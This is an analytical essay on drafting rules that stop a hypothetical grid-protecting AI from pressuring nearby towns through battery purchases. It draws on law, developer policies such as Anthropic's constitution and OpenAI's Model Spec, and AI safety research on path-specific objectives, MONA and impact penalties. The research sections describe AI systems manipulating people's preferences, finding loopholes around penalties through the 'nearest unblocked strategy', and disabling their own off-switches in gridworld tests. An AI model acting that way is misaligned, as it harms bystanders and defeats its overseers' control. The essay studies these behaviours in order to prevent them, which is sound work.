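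In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not yet published a draft law to implement the Platform Work Directive. The Czech government has a draft, and Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expects its key provisions to apply from 1 January 2027. Poland's draft goes beyond what the directive requires. It would let labour inspectors start proceedings to reclassify someone as an employee without waiting for the worker to apply (The Legal 500, *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive*, 2026).

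Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, who fears that the Czech government could use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken employment law in other sectors. The Commission can refer countries that are late in implementing the directive to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays with an earlier directive on whistle-blowers. Until their governments implement the directive, many riders can't hold the platform to its rule against undue pressure.

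### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin favor rules that do not depend on anyone's state of mind. Much of the law, from defamation to criminal law, makes liability depend on what someone intended or knew, but they argue that AI systems have no intentions. If courts kept their usual tests, a company could replace an employee with a program and escape liability for conduct that would have been unlawful if the employee had done it.

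Ayres and Balkin suggest two ways to prevent this. The law can treat an AI as if it intended the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions, or it can hold the AI's conduct to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of intent. In either case, the people and companies that design and use the system are responsible for what it does, much as an employer is responsible for what an employee does. Like Valentini's definition, either approach would cover a developer who builds an AI that has no information about bystanders.

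The premise that AI systems lack intentions is open to doubt. By Ward and colleagues' test, a program can have intentions without having an inner life, and the European Commission is willing to attribute an objective to an AI system. But Ayres and Balkin's conclusion may hold even if the premise is false, because a court may be unable to discover a system's intentions, and an objective standard doesn't require it to.

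A stronger objection to their first suggestion is that treating every foreseeable result as intended ignores the difference between an AI that wants the towns to join and one that merely expects them to. Only the first has a reason to buy more batteries when a town holds out, so treating them alike also loses some information about which system is dangerous. American criminal law has rejected a similar shortcut for people. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge may not tell a jury to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. That rule protects people who may go to prison. An AI does not face that danger, so the rule is more relevant if the operator faces criminal punishment for what its AI supposedly intended.

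Reasonable care needs a benchmark. Using a competent human buyer as the benchmark would be lenient for a system that can forecast many markets at once. But if the benchmark is the best forecasting system available, a small operator could be at fault for not buying it.

Objective standards can also make people too cautious. In the US, public officials can win a defamation case only if the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This rule is meant to protect reporters who make honest mistakes. If AI developers were liable for every unreasonable error about a politician, they might make their systems refuse to discuss politicians. Similarly, an operator that had to pay for every foreseeable price rise might forbid the guardian AI to buy even the smaller batch of batteries, although that purchase changes no town's choice and removes most of the risk to the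 grid. This is a reason to set a threshold for how much pressure counts, but it doesn't require going back to a test of intention.

### Anthropic's hard constraints

Developers also write rules for the AI itself. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The version published in January 2026 relies mostly on the model's judgement, but it includes a short list of hard constraints that Claude should never break, whatever anyone tells it. For example, Claude should never take part in attempts to create weapons capable of mass casualties, attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, or seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. The list does not include putting pressure on bystanders through prices.

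Anthropic limits these constraints to flagrant cases, in which Claude would be "clearly and knowingly" doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely that it is. The test is foresight, so Claude can break a constraint without wanting the result, but does not break one by contributing to a disaster it had no reason to expect. Anthropic leaves less certain cases to Claude's overall judgement.

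Clauses about the towns would treat the large purchase very differently depending on which rule's operative words they used.

| Words in the clause | AI buys to make the towns join | AI foresees that they will join | AI does not model the towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In order to" obtain an act | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique with the "objective" or "effect" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
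| "Clearly and knowingly", or thinks it quite likely | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| "Undue pressure" | Forbidden if undue | Forbidden if undue | Forbidden if undue |

The hard constraints restrict Claude's own actions and do not require it to stop others from doing the same things, so it can always obey all of them at once by refusing to act. A non-interference clause in this form would have the same advantage, since the guardian AI could always comply by buying nothing. Any harm from its compliance would then fall on the people who depend on the grid.

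For harms outside the list, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh factors such as how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. It holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions than for what it does on request. It also treats harm Claude causes directly as worse than harm that happens through someone else's free choice, just as a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who taught a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

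That comparison suits a chatbot that gives out information, but it fits incentive effects less well, because they always work through other people's choices. The battery sellers chose to raise their prices and the towns chose to join the grid, so an operator could compare the guardian AI to the locksmith who only taught the class. A better reading would be that the towns' choice was not free in the relevant sense, because the AI had changed what it cost them. Anyone applying such a rule would first have to decide whether the choice was free, which is the same question that divides philosophers of coercion.

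### OpenAI's rules on side effects

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In the versions from late 2025, its most basic commitments describe outcomes without mentioning what the model knows. OpenAI states that its models should never be used to facilitate critical harms such as terrorism or the creation of biological weapons, and that it will not allow people to use them to undermine human autonomy. Read literally, this covers a model that helps a terrorist without realising it. A model cannot follow such a rule by itself, because it cannot refuse to take part in something it has not noticed. OpenAI can do more, such as monitoring how people use its models, so the wording works better as a standard for the company than as an instruction to a model.

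The Model Spec also addresses side effects directly in its rules for models that carry out long tasks on their own. Such a model should stay within a scope agreed with the people it works for. The scope covers which smaller goals it may pursue, when it must stop and ask, and which side effects are acceptable, including costs and the acquisition of resources. The model should keep side effects small and prefer reversible steps.

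These rules fit the guardian AI better than most laws do. Buying batteries counts as acquiring a resource, so an AI following the rules would have to consider whether its operator had accepted the consequences of buying so many. The AI would not have to intend the price rise for the rule to apply, but it would need some idea that the purchase might have side effects.

But the side effects fall on people who did not agree to them. If the operator tells the AI that higher prices for outsiders are acceptable, the AI has stayed within its agreed scope, and only the Model Spec's more general rules about harm are left to protect the towns from a bill of 190. An operator whose only task is to protect the grid has little reason to reject those prices.

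## Writing a clause against intended pressure

An intent clause would bind the guardian AI even if its operator accepted higher prices for outsiders. The simplest version would forbid the AI from raising the cost of a town's own electricity supply in order to change what the town does.

### What the clause leaves the AI free to do

Buying a lot of something raises its price for others, so an AI that had to avoid affecting other people's choices could do very little in a market. Financial regulators face the same problem, since every large trade moves a price. According to Carroll and colleagues, the legal definition of market manipulation requires intent in the US but not in the UK. A test of intent is therefore one way to allow honest trading, but not the only one.

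Research on AI systems that can change what their users want suggests that a wider ban would stop the guardian AI from taking many useful actions. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight objectives for such systems and found flaws in all of them. Some led to influence that people might not want, and others were so cautious that in many settings the best policy was to do nothing. The paper is about preferences rather than prices, but the guardian AI would face a similar trade-off wherever a modest purchase could change somebody's choice.

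An intent clause also removes the AI's reason to look for effective ways to influence people. The same paper describes Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to like them if an AI showed them to him. The AI gets a reward of −100 the first time, because Bob hates what he sees, but the exposure changes his tastes, and each later showing yields 100. If the AI adds up these rewards over three or more rounds, its best policy is to convert him. A guardian AI that gained when towns joined would similarly have reason to find out which towns were closest to giving up their own supply, or to time its purchases for the week when councils set their budgets. Without that gain, it might still raise the towns' bills, but it would have no reason to study the towns.

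### Scoring a plan as if the towns did not react

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a training method. Ordinary training rewards an AI for everything its action brings about. A path-specific objective leaves out any reward that reaches the AI through a protected variable. They call such variables "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what value they should have and easy to do harm by steering them deliberately. Political beliefs may be delicate, and a market price may be too, since the law may forbid deliberate attempts to move it.

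Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action and Z the protected variable. Apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking, the score of a is

U(a, with Z as it would be under ā),

where U is the AI's ordinary utility. The AI gets credit for everything else that a changes, but not for any change in Z.

In the grid example, the purchase can affect the risk of failure by two routes:

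- purchase → risk of failure
- purchase → price of local supply → towns' choice → risk of failure

Here the protected variable is the towns' choice, and the default is the small purchase. Every town stays local under the default, so the designers score every purchase as if every town stayed local. The figures are expected yearly losses, so lower is better.

| The AI's purchase | Ordinary objective | Path-specific, if only the towns' joining makes the grid safer | Path-specific, if the extra batteries do |
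|---|---|---|---|
| No batteries | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Some batteries | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Many batteries | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

If the safety gain depends on the towns, the large purchase no longer scores better than the small one, so the AI prefers the small one if the extra batteries cost anything. If the batteries produce the gain themselves, the large purchase keeps its whole advantage of 1,000.

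The method also handles mixed reasons without anyone having to decide which reason was the real one. In one such case, the extra batteries and the towns' joining each provide half of the gain. With the towns' choice fixed, the large purchase reduces the loss to 2,500. If the extra batteries cost 300 a year, the total is 2,800, which is still below 3,000, so the AI buys them. If they cost 600, the total is 3,100, so the AI doesn't buy them, although an ordinary AI would because it expects a total of 2,600.

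In the paper's simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the agent's score is calculated as if the person stays where they are, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

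If the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short path, even if it pushed them in by mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think designers often want this, because the agent can respond to changes in its surroundings. The same behavior could be a problem in the guardian AI, though. After buying too many batteries by mistake, the AI might rely on the towns' demand and retire other equipment, which would make it dangerous to let the towns leave again. A drafter can prevent this by requiring the AI to reverse accidental pressure where it safely can.

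Designers also need to estimate what the protected variable would have been under the default. They can simulate a policy they trust, predict how the variable would change by itself, or freeze it at its present value. Freezing is easy but can give the wrong estimate. If three towns' generators were about to wear out, a frozen model would still show those towns as local. Freezing preferences can also cause harm. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that judges everything by what a user wanted at the start. If the user began by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot might keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

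The score is also hard to measure. Designers cannot determine from experiments alone how much of a result came through the protected variable, except for effects over a single time step. They need a simulation or further assumptions, and if their model of how the towns affect the grid is wrong, the score will be wrong.

### Choices that withstand side effects

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to influence a protected variable, but the AI may still affect that variable systematically while pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues state the same limit for the concept of incentive that the method relies on. The method therefore permits the large purchase, as an intent clause does, when the extra batteries themselves make the grid safer, whether the AI merely predicts that the towns will join or has no model of them.

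Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if the protected variable is "stable", meaning that undirected disturbances are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear arguments from many sides. They also say that an example can show that a variable is unstable, but that one can hardly prove that it is stable.

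In their own experiment, which lacked this stability, users of a simulated recommendation system became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Protecting users' preferences slowed the drift but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused faster drift because they showed people the same topics more often.

A choice is more likely to withstand disturbance if the person strongly prefers one option, if different disturbances tend to cancel out, and if the person can change her mind later. Someone choosing a newspaper from a dozen, with no long subscription, is well placed in all three respects, but the towns are not. They prefer local supply by only 30 a year, so a rise from 100 to 131 is enough to move them. The AI's purchases always push the price up, so their effects don't cancel out. A town that sells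 its generator after joining may also be unable to go back when batteries become cheaper.

Side effects are especially dangerous when they grow with success at the permitted task. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising. A system whose only goal was to interest her would radicalise her more as it improved. The guardian AI's task has the same structure if the batteries that best protect the grid are the ones the towns need. In such cases, a drafter needs to limit the effect itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for example, proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, whether intentionally or as a by-product.

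### The nearest unblocked strategy

So far, the AI has had no interest in the towns' reaction. If it still gains when they join, and the clause forbids only certain ways of making them join, it has a reason to look for other ways. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose designers add a penalty that they think rules out every plan of the kind it ranks highest. The AI's next choice may then be the most similar plan that avoids the penalty. For example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy might plan to give them heroin. If its designers penalise that, it might turn to cocaine, and later to paying other people to hand out the heroin.

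The problem arises when an AI chooses plans by their consequences and has many to choose from. A designer could check every square in noughts and crosses for a loophole, but not every way to influence a market. A similar problem arose in a naval wargame in the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko found that warships could serve as fuel tenders and swap places with damaged ships. The organisers changed the rules, but the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One allowed a damaged ship to sink itself so that it would not slow the fleet.

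If a clause forbade the guardian AI to buy batteries to pressure the towns, the AI could instead rent the warehouses where the towns store their batteries, or hire the only electricians who service their generators. A clause against pressuring the towns' choice by any means would cover all of these. But the AI could still pressure them through a plan whose real benefit to the grid makes it look innocent.

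In a variant of the case of mixed reasons, the AI can buy either extra batteries for 300 a year or flywheels for 200 a year. Flywheels store energy in a spinning mass, and the towns do not use them. Either purchase by itself reduces the risk of failure from 0.3% to 0.25%. Only the batteries also make the towns join, which reduces the risk further, to 0.2%. The totals include the price of the extra equipment.

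| Plan | Total if the towns' choice stays fixed | Total once the towns react |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchase only | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Small purchase and flywheels | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Small purchase and extra batteries | 2,800 | 2,300 |

Suppose the clause only rules out plans that would not be worthwhile without the towns' reaction. The batteries pass, because 2,800 is less than 3,000. If the AI may then choose whichever permitted plan has the lowest real total, it buys the batteries. The towns' reaction has decided the choice, yet the operator can truthfully say that the batteries make the grid safer by themselves. A path-specific objective avoids this because it ranks every plan with the towns' choice held fixed, and so favours the flywheels. An intent clause should likewise apply to how the AI ranks permitted plans, as well as to whether each plan has a legitimate use.

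Even a correct ranking rule can fail if another variable acts as a proxy for the protected one. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) warns that removing an incentive means little in practice if such a proxy remains. Suppose that in all the AI's data, electricians in the towns lose work whenever the towns join the grid. The AI might then predict a safer grid from the electricians' lost work instead of from the towns' choice. Holding the towns' choice fixed would not change that prediction, so the AI would still favour plans that put the electricians out of work, which are the plans that make the towns join.

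Designers can fix such loopholes one at a time only if they notice them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes rewarding each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness, but not for what later happens. The paper proves that the AI then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. A guardian AI trained this way would get no credit for a purchase that unexpectedly led the towns to join a year later. But the overseer must not reward a purchase because it is expected to make them join, or the AI would again be trained towards the forbidden aim. The paper also cautions that removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour, because an AI may have acquired a character that leads it to pursue things its training does not directly reward.

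### What a record of rejected plans would show

A guardian AI that buys the batteries may have been trying to influence the towns' choice, or it may not have cared about the towns. It may also never have thought of flywheels, or the supplier may have been unable to deliver them before winter. The invoice doesn't show which of these happened, but a record of the plans the AI rejected might. For each plan, the AI should log the score with the towns' choice held fixed, the score with their reaction included, and any other reason for ruling the plan out. It should log these before it buys anything, because an explanation written afterwards is easier to tailor.

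If the log shows that the AI considered flywheels, scored them better than batteries when the towns' choice was held fixed, and had no other reason to reject them, the towns' reaction is the most likely explanation for its choice. If flywheels do not appear in the log, investigators can suggest them to a copy of the AI and see whether it switches. They can also swap the side effects in a simulation, so that the towns need flywheels and have no use for batteries. An AI that did not care whether the towns joined would choose flywheels in both cases because they are cheaper, while one that wanted the towns to join would choose batteries in the original case and flywheels in the swapped one. Both would choose flywheels in the swapped case, so that result is useful only when compared with the original choice.

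A pattern over many decisions is better evidence of intent than one purchase. Suppose investigators find ten decisions in which two plans were equally good for the grid but one put more pressure on the towns. An AI that chose at random, with equal odds, would pick the plan with more pressure nine or more times in only about 1% of such sets. Finding that many would be suspicious but not conclusive, since a habit of using the largest supplier could produce the same pattern, so investigators would have to check for such habits.

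Sometimes the selection happens outside the AI. An operator might try ten versions of the guardian AI and keep the one with the fewest grid failures. If that version drives the towns onto the grid, the operator has selected for pressure even though no version aimed at it. Carroll and colleagues warn in their paper on manipulation that repeated retraining and tuning could favour manipulative strategies, even when each system optimises only short-term results. The recommendation experiment addressed a similar problem by using the path-specific score to decide which systems to copy. An intent clause should therefore cover the operator's reasons for keeping a version as well as the AI's reasons for choosing a plan.

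### What the drafter has to specify

The clause should name the choices it protects. A good description would be whether each town runs its own electricity supply and what that supply costs the town. "The towns' interests" is too vague, because almost any purchase affects them, and "the price of batteries" is too broad, because the AI has to consider that price when it decides what it can afford. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regard deciding what to protect as a complicated ethical question, so the drafter should not leave it to the engineers who draw the diagram. The clause also needs a default, such as the small purchase, so that everyone knows what the towns would have done without the disputed plan.

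The drafter also has to specify how finely a judge should describe what the AI intended, since a finer description can separate an aim from the harm it involves. The clause can state that aiming at any step through which the AI expects to change a protected choice counts as aiming at the change itself. Because the operator has access to the system, it should have to translate the AI's internal variables into the terms of the clause.

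For the grid, the central rule could read: "When the AI compares plans, it must give no credit for any change in whether a town runs its own electricity supply or in what that supply costs the town." This covers both forcing towns to join and stopping them from running their generators. It also covers failed attempts, because the AI breaks the rule when it gives the credit, whether or not any town changes its mind.

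The burden of proof matters because the operator holds almost all the evidence about intention. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with recommendation systems, where outside researchers seldom get access and companies have little reason to help demonstrate manipulation. The towns can reasonably be expected to show that the purchase raised the cost of their supply by more than a stated amount. The operator should then have to show, from the log and from tests on a copy of the AI, that the AI would have chosen the same plan if the towns' choice had been fixed. If the operator kept no usable log, the judge should presume that the AI intended the pressure. Otherwise, an operator would do better to keep no records. The presumption suits orders to release batteries or compensate the towns better than it suits criminal penalties, for which a court may require proof of intent.

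## Writing a clause against foreseen or actual pressure

If the extra batteries make the grid safer by themselves, an intent clause lets the guardian AI buy them even when it knows that ten towns will lose their affordable supply. A drafter who finds this unacceptable can forbid pressure that the AI predicts. A simple foresight clause might read: "The AI must not carry out a plan that it thinks at least 50% likely to make a town give up its own electricity supply." This clause covers an AI that expects the towns to join, but not one that has no model of the towns.

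### Deliberate ignorance and the duty to predict

The operator decides what the AI tries to predict, and under this clause a forecast about bystanders can only rule plans out. Suppose the extra batteries cost 300 a year and save 1,000. An operator whose AI models the towns has to give up the net saving of 700 a year, which it could keep if the AI ignored them. The clause therefore gives operators a financial reason not to have their AI predict effects on bystanders.

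Under the criminal law doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat someone who strongly suspects a fact and avoids confirming it as if he knew it. This would apply to an operator who suspected that the purchases were hurting the towns and removed the towns from the AI's model. It wouldn't apply to a developer who never thought about bystanders, because he had no suspicion to confirm.

The usual fix is a duty to predict, which treats the AI as having foreseen whatever a reasonable forecast would have shown. The Model Penal Code's definition of negligence and the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin favour work much the same way. The duty needs a limit, since every purchase affects somebody. A drafter could require a forecast only before purchases that would raise the price of something by more than, say, 5%. The AI would then have to find out who else needs batteries before the large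 purchase, but not before replacing a single faulty one.

The probability threshold also misses risks that add up across plans. Suppose the AI makes 50 purchases in a year, each with an independent 4% chance of driving one town off its own supply. Each purchase falls well below the threshold, but the AI should expect two such results on average, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. The clause should therefore apply to a year's plans together as well as to each plan separately.

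### An AI that foresees almost everything

A clause against all foreseen pressure would restrict a very capable AI too much. Such an AI might predict that a delivery lorry will hold up a commuter, who will then take a different train. That is pressure, because it changes the commuter's choice, so the clause would forbid the delivery.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a similar difficulty for systems that are penalized for changing the world. In chaotic surroundings, almost any action alters later details, such as the weather. A strong penalty then stops the system from doing anything, and a weak one may not prevent real harm. They expect this problem to be worse for systems that predict well, but advise against making such systems predict less, because a system needs its predictions to avoid side effects.

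A better solution is to restrict the clause to pressure that is avoidable and not trivial, as Valentini does in her definition of coercion. For such an AI, whether the clause applies depends mostly on what counts as "trivial", so that word needs a figure. In the grid example, the clause could ignore any rise of up to 25 a year in the cost of a town's own supply. This would exempt the small purchase, which adds 20, but not the large one, which adds 90.

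A threshold doesn't deal with large effects that happen by chance. Suppose each town has a 5% chance every year of giving up its own supply because its generator fails. The AI's lorries might delay a repair crew in traffic and so change which town's generator fails, while leaving every town's chance at 5%. Someone who compared the exact histories with and without the lorries would conclude that the AI had harmed one town and rescued another. Lindner and colleagues discuss a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare probabilities instead. By that measure the lorries make no difference, whereas the large purchase raises each town's chance of giving up its supply from 5% to nearly 100%. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that worked this way.

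An AI with very good foresight also knows what will happen if it does nothing. If its inaction would let a power grid fail, that failure would force people to change their plans too. A clause that covered foreseen results of inaction could therefore leave the AI with no permitted option. The clause should cover only the pressure that the AI's actions add to a stated default.

### Penalties for changing the world

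An effects clause covers even an AI with no model of the towns, so a judge need only establish how much the cost of local supply rose and why. This is workable for holding an operator liable afterwards, but while the AI is still choosing a plan, it can obey the clause only by predicting effects. Engineers therefore turn the clause into an impact penalty, which lowers the score of plans that change the world or other people's options. In practice the penalty also depends on foresight, because it does not count effects that the AI's model leaves out.

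Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the costs that a decision imposes on other people. If everyone likes a side effect, they pointed out, there is no need to avoid it. The penalties that researchers have since proposed mostly fit the formula

score = task reward − β × d(x, b),

where x is the actual state of the world, b is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are and β is the weight of the penalty.

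An early version penalised an AI for making its starting state unreachable. This measure treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad, since neither can be undone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead average the loss over all possible states:

d(x, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0).

Here S is the set of possible states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the AI can get from x to s. R is 1 if the AI is already at s and 0 if it can never get there. With discounting, R also falls with each step needed to reach s. Taking the maximum means that only losses in reachability count.

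They tested the idea in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so under the older measure both incurred the full penalty and the agent took the short one. Relative reachability penalised the corner route more, because it ruled out every state in which the box was somewhere else, and the agent took the longer route.

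This measure could fail to protect the towns, because it is based on which outcomes the AI can reach rather than which outcomes the towns can reach. If the AI can release its batteries at any time and the towns still have their generators, the AI can still bring about a world with cheap local supply. Without discounting, the penalty for leaving the towns unable to reach that world themselves would be zero.

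Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of extra goals, which can be random, and the AI loses reward for any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|.

Qᵢ(a) is the total reward the AI could expect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing. To make the penalty independent of the size of the rewards, the designer can divide it by the sum of the Qᵢ(∅) and multiply the result by a weight, λ. Suppose the guardian AI could earn 10 on each of two extra goals after doing nothing, and a purchase would change these amounts to 14 and 8. The penalty is 4 + 2 = 6, or 0.3 after dividing by 20. With the paper's default weight of 0.67, the purchase lowers the AI's reward by about 0.2.

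Gains count as well as losses because an AI that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The full method passed all five tests. An ordinary agent failed the first three, and the form of relative reachability they tried failed the off-switch and vase tests. Even five random goals could be enough to prevent side effects. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) reports that a later version also worked well in SafeLife, a more complicated test environment.

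Counting gains might protect the towns by accident. A large stock of batteries would let the guardian AI do many things it could not do before, so the AI could incur a penalty even if it had no model of the towns. But the penalty would be the same for batteries that nobody else wanted.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the AI to do something else afterwards. The AI gets a bonus for leaving the world in a state from which it could complete a random future task. If the task would take n steps from there and m steps from where a default policy would have left the world, the bonus in a predictable world is proportional to

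min(γⁿ, γᵐ),

averaged over the possible tasks, with γ between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.9 and a task that is five steps away by default. The AI gets 0.59 if it leaves the task five steps away and only 0.12 if it leaves it twenty steps away. Bringing the task within two steps still earns 0.59, so the AI gains nothing by improving on the default.

This comparison with the default prevents meddling. In a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, the agent took the sushi off the belt when it lacked the comparison, because a future task might involve the sushi, but left it alone when the comparison was added. The exact method also avoided every side effect in three other worlds, but it ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes. An approximation could handle that puzzle and caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

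### Penalties for harming other people's prospects

Alamdari and colleagues point out that these methods consider only the AI's own future abilities. In their method, the AI receives an additional reward when it finishes in state s:

γα Σ P(V)V(s).

V(s) describes how well someone else could expect to do from state s, and P(V) is the probability that this description is correct. The "caring coefficient" α is the weight on other people's prospects. A stricter version replaces V(s) with min(V(s), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. The AI then loses reward for leaving others worse off but gains none for leaving them better off.

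In one experiment, two agents each need to make a box in a factory, and there is only one key. They act at the same time, and the first agent receives a share of the second's reward.

| Weight on the other agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
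| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key costs the first agent 1 and saves the second 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough.

But a large weight can lead the AI to meddle. In another of their examples, someone has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 whenever anyone walks through it. The AI walks round the garden when it puts a weight of 1 on the gardener, but at a weight of 10 it spends 50 on a fence, which forces a third party to take the long way too. The AI has protected one bystander by restricting another, which a non-interference clause should not encourage.

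For the towns, the result depends on what V includes. If V includes their share of the losses from grid failures, the large purchase improves each town's prospects by 770, and the stricter version imposes no penalty. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might do harm and then just enough good to offset it. A drafter can prevent this by making V depend only on the protected option, which here is the cost of a town's own supply. Alamdari and colleagues also leave open how to obtain realistic descriptions of other people's prospects and how to compare rewards between people.

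Later research shows that an assistant can leave a bystander worse off while trying to help someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a 2025 paper, an AI assists a simulated user while a simulated bystander acts in the same environment. The assistant tries to increase the user's empowerment, roughly her control over what happens next, so it doesn't need to know her goals. The paper compares the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference policy, and finds that the assistant can reduce it even in very simple settings. An operator's satisfaction with the guardian AI is therefore poor evidence that the towns are safe from it.

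### What to compare the world with

An impact penalty can make an AI behave worse if the designer chooses the wrong baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI started, which is the obvious choice, the AI has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. With this baseline, the 2018 agents also took the sushi off the belt. If a town were about to join the grid because its generator was worn out, a guardian AI with this baseline would have a reason to keep the town off the grid.

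The designer can instead set the baseline as the world as it would have been if the AI had never acted. This removes the reason to meddle but can give the AI a reason to undo its own good work. In one gridworld, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a guardian AI that had been rewarded for preventing a grid failure in January might allow one in February to bring the world closer to the baseline.

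Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The AI incurs a single penalty when it moves the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But this also removes good reasons to undo things. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) imagine an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for opening the door even if it then closes it, so it has no incentive to do so. A guardian AI that had already incurred the penalty for raising battery prices would likewise have no incentive to release the batteries after the winter.

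A baseline that resets after every action also makes a limit easy to evade. Suppose no single decision may raise the cost of a town's own supply by more than 25. The AI could buy its batteries in nine lots that each add 10, raising the cost from 100 to 190 without breaking the rule.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using causes to separate good undoing from bad. The AI should not undo the consequences of achieving its goal, but it may undo other effects. Fewer blackouts are a consequence of a safer grid, so the AI must not undo them. Expensive local supply is not a consequence of a safer grid, at least where the batteries reduce the risk by themselves, so the AI may undo it with a subsidy. They consider the idea unfinished for tasks that have no clear end, and protecting a grid is such a task.

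Researchers also disagree about whether the baseline has to be safe. Lindner and colleagues think it should be, and note that doing nothing is disastrous when an AI is driving a car. Krakovna and colleagues reply, in effect, that the baseline only shows what would happen by default, and that an AI does not cause the bad results of the default. A drafter can accept both arguments by using two reference points. To measure what the AI did to the towns, the judge should compare their costs with what they would have been without its purchases. While the AI waits for permission to do more, it should fall back on the small purchase, because buying nothing would leave a 1% yearly risk of failure.

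### Choosing a weight or a cap

Suppose the guardian AI multiplies the towns' combined losses by a weight, adds the expected cost of a grid failure, and picks the purchase with the lowest total. Each town's loss is the rise in what it actually pays, which is 20 after the small purchase and 30 after the large one. The total again leaves out the price of the batteries.

| The AI's purchase | Expected failure cost | Towns' total loss | Total, weight 5 | Total, weight 20 | Total, weight 40 |
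|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No batteries | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Some batteries | 3,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| Many batteries | 2,000 | 300 | 3,500 | 8,000 | 14,000 |

Buying many batteries instead of some saves another 1,000 and costs the towns another 100, so it is worthwhile if the weight is below 10. Buying some instead of none saves 7,000 and costs the towns 200, so it is worthwhile if the weight is below 35. The AI therefore buys many batteries at weights below 10, some between 10 and 35, and none above 35.

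With a weight of 1, the AI would treat the towns' money like anyone else's and still make the large purchase. To justify a weight of 20, a drafter has to argue that the towns' choice matters apart from their bills. Measuring the loss of that choice directly, as the rise in the cost of a town's own supply, would be clearer. The total losses are then 200 for the small purchase and 900 for the large one, and the AI makes the small purchase at any weight between about 1.4 and 35.

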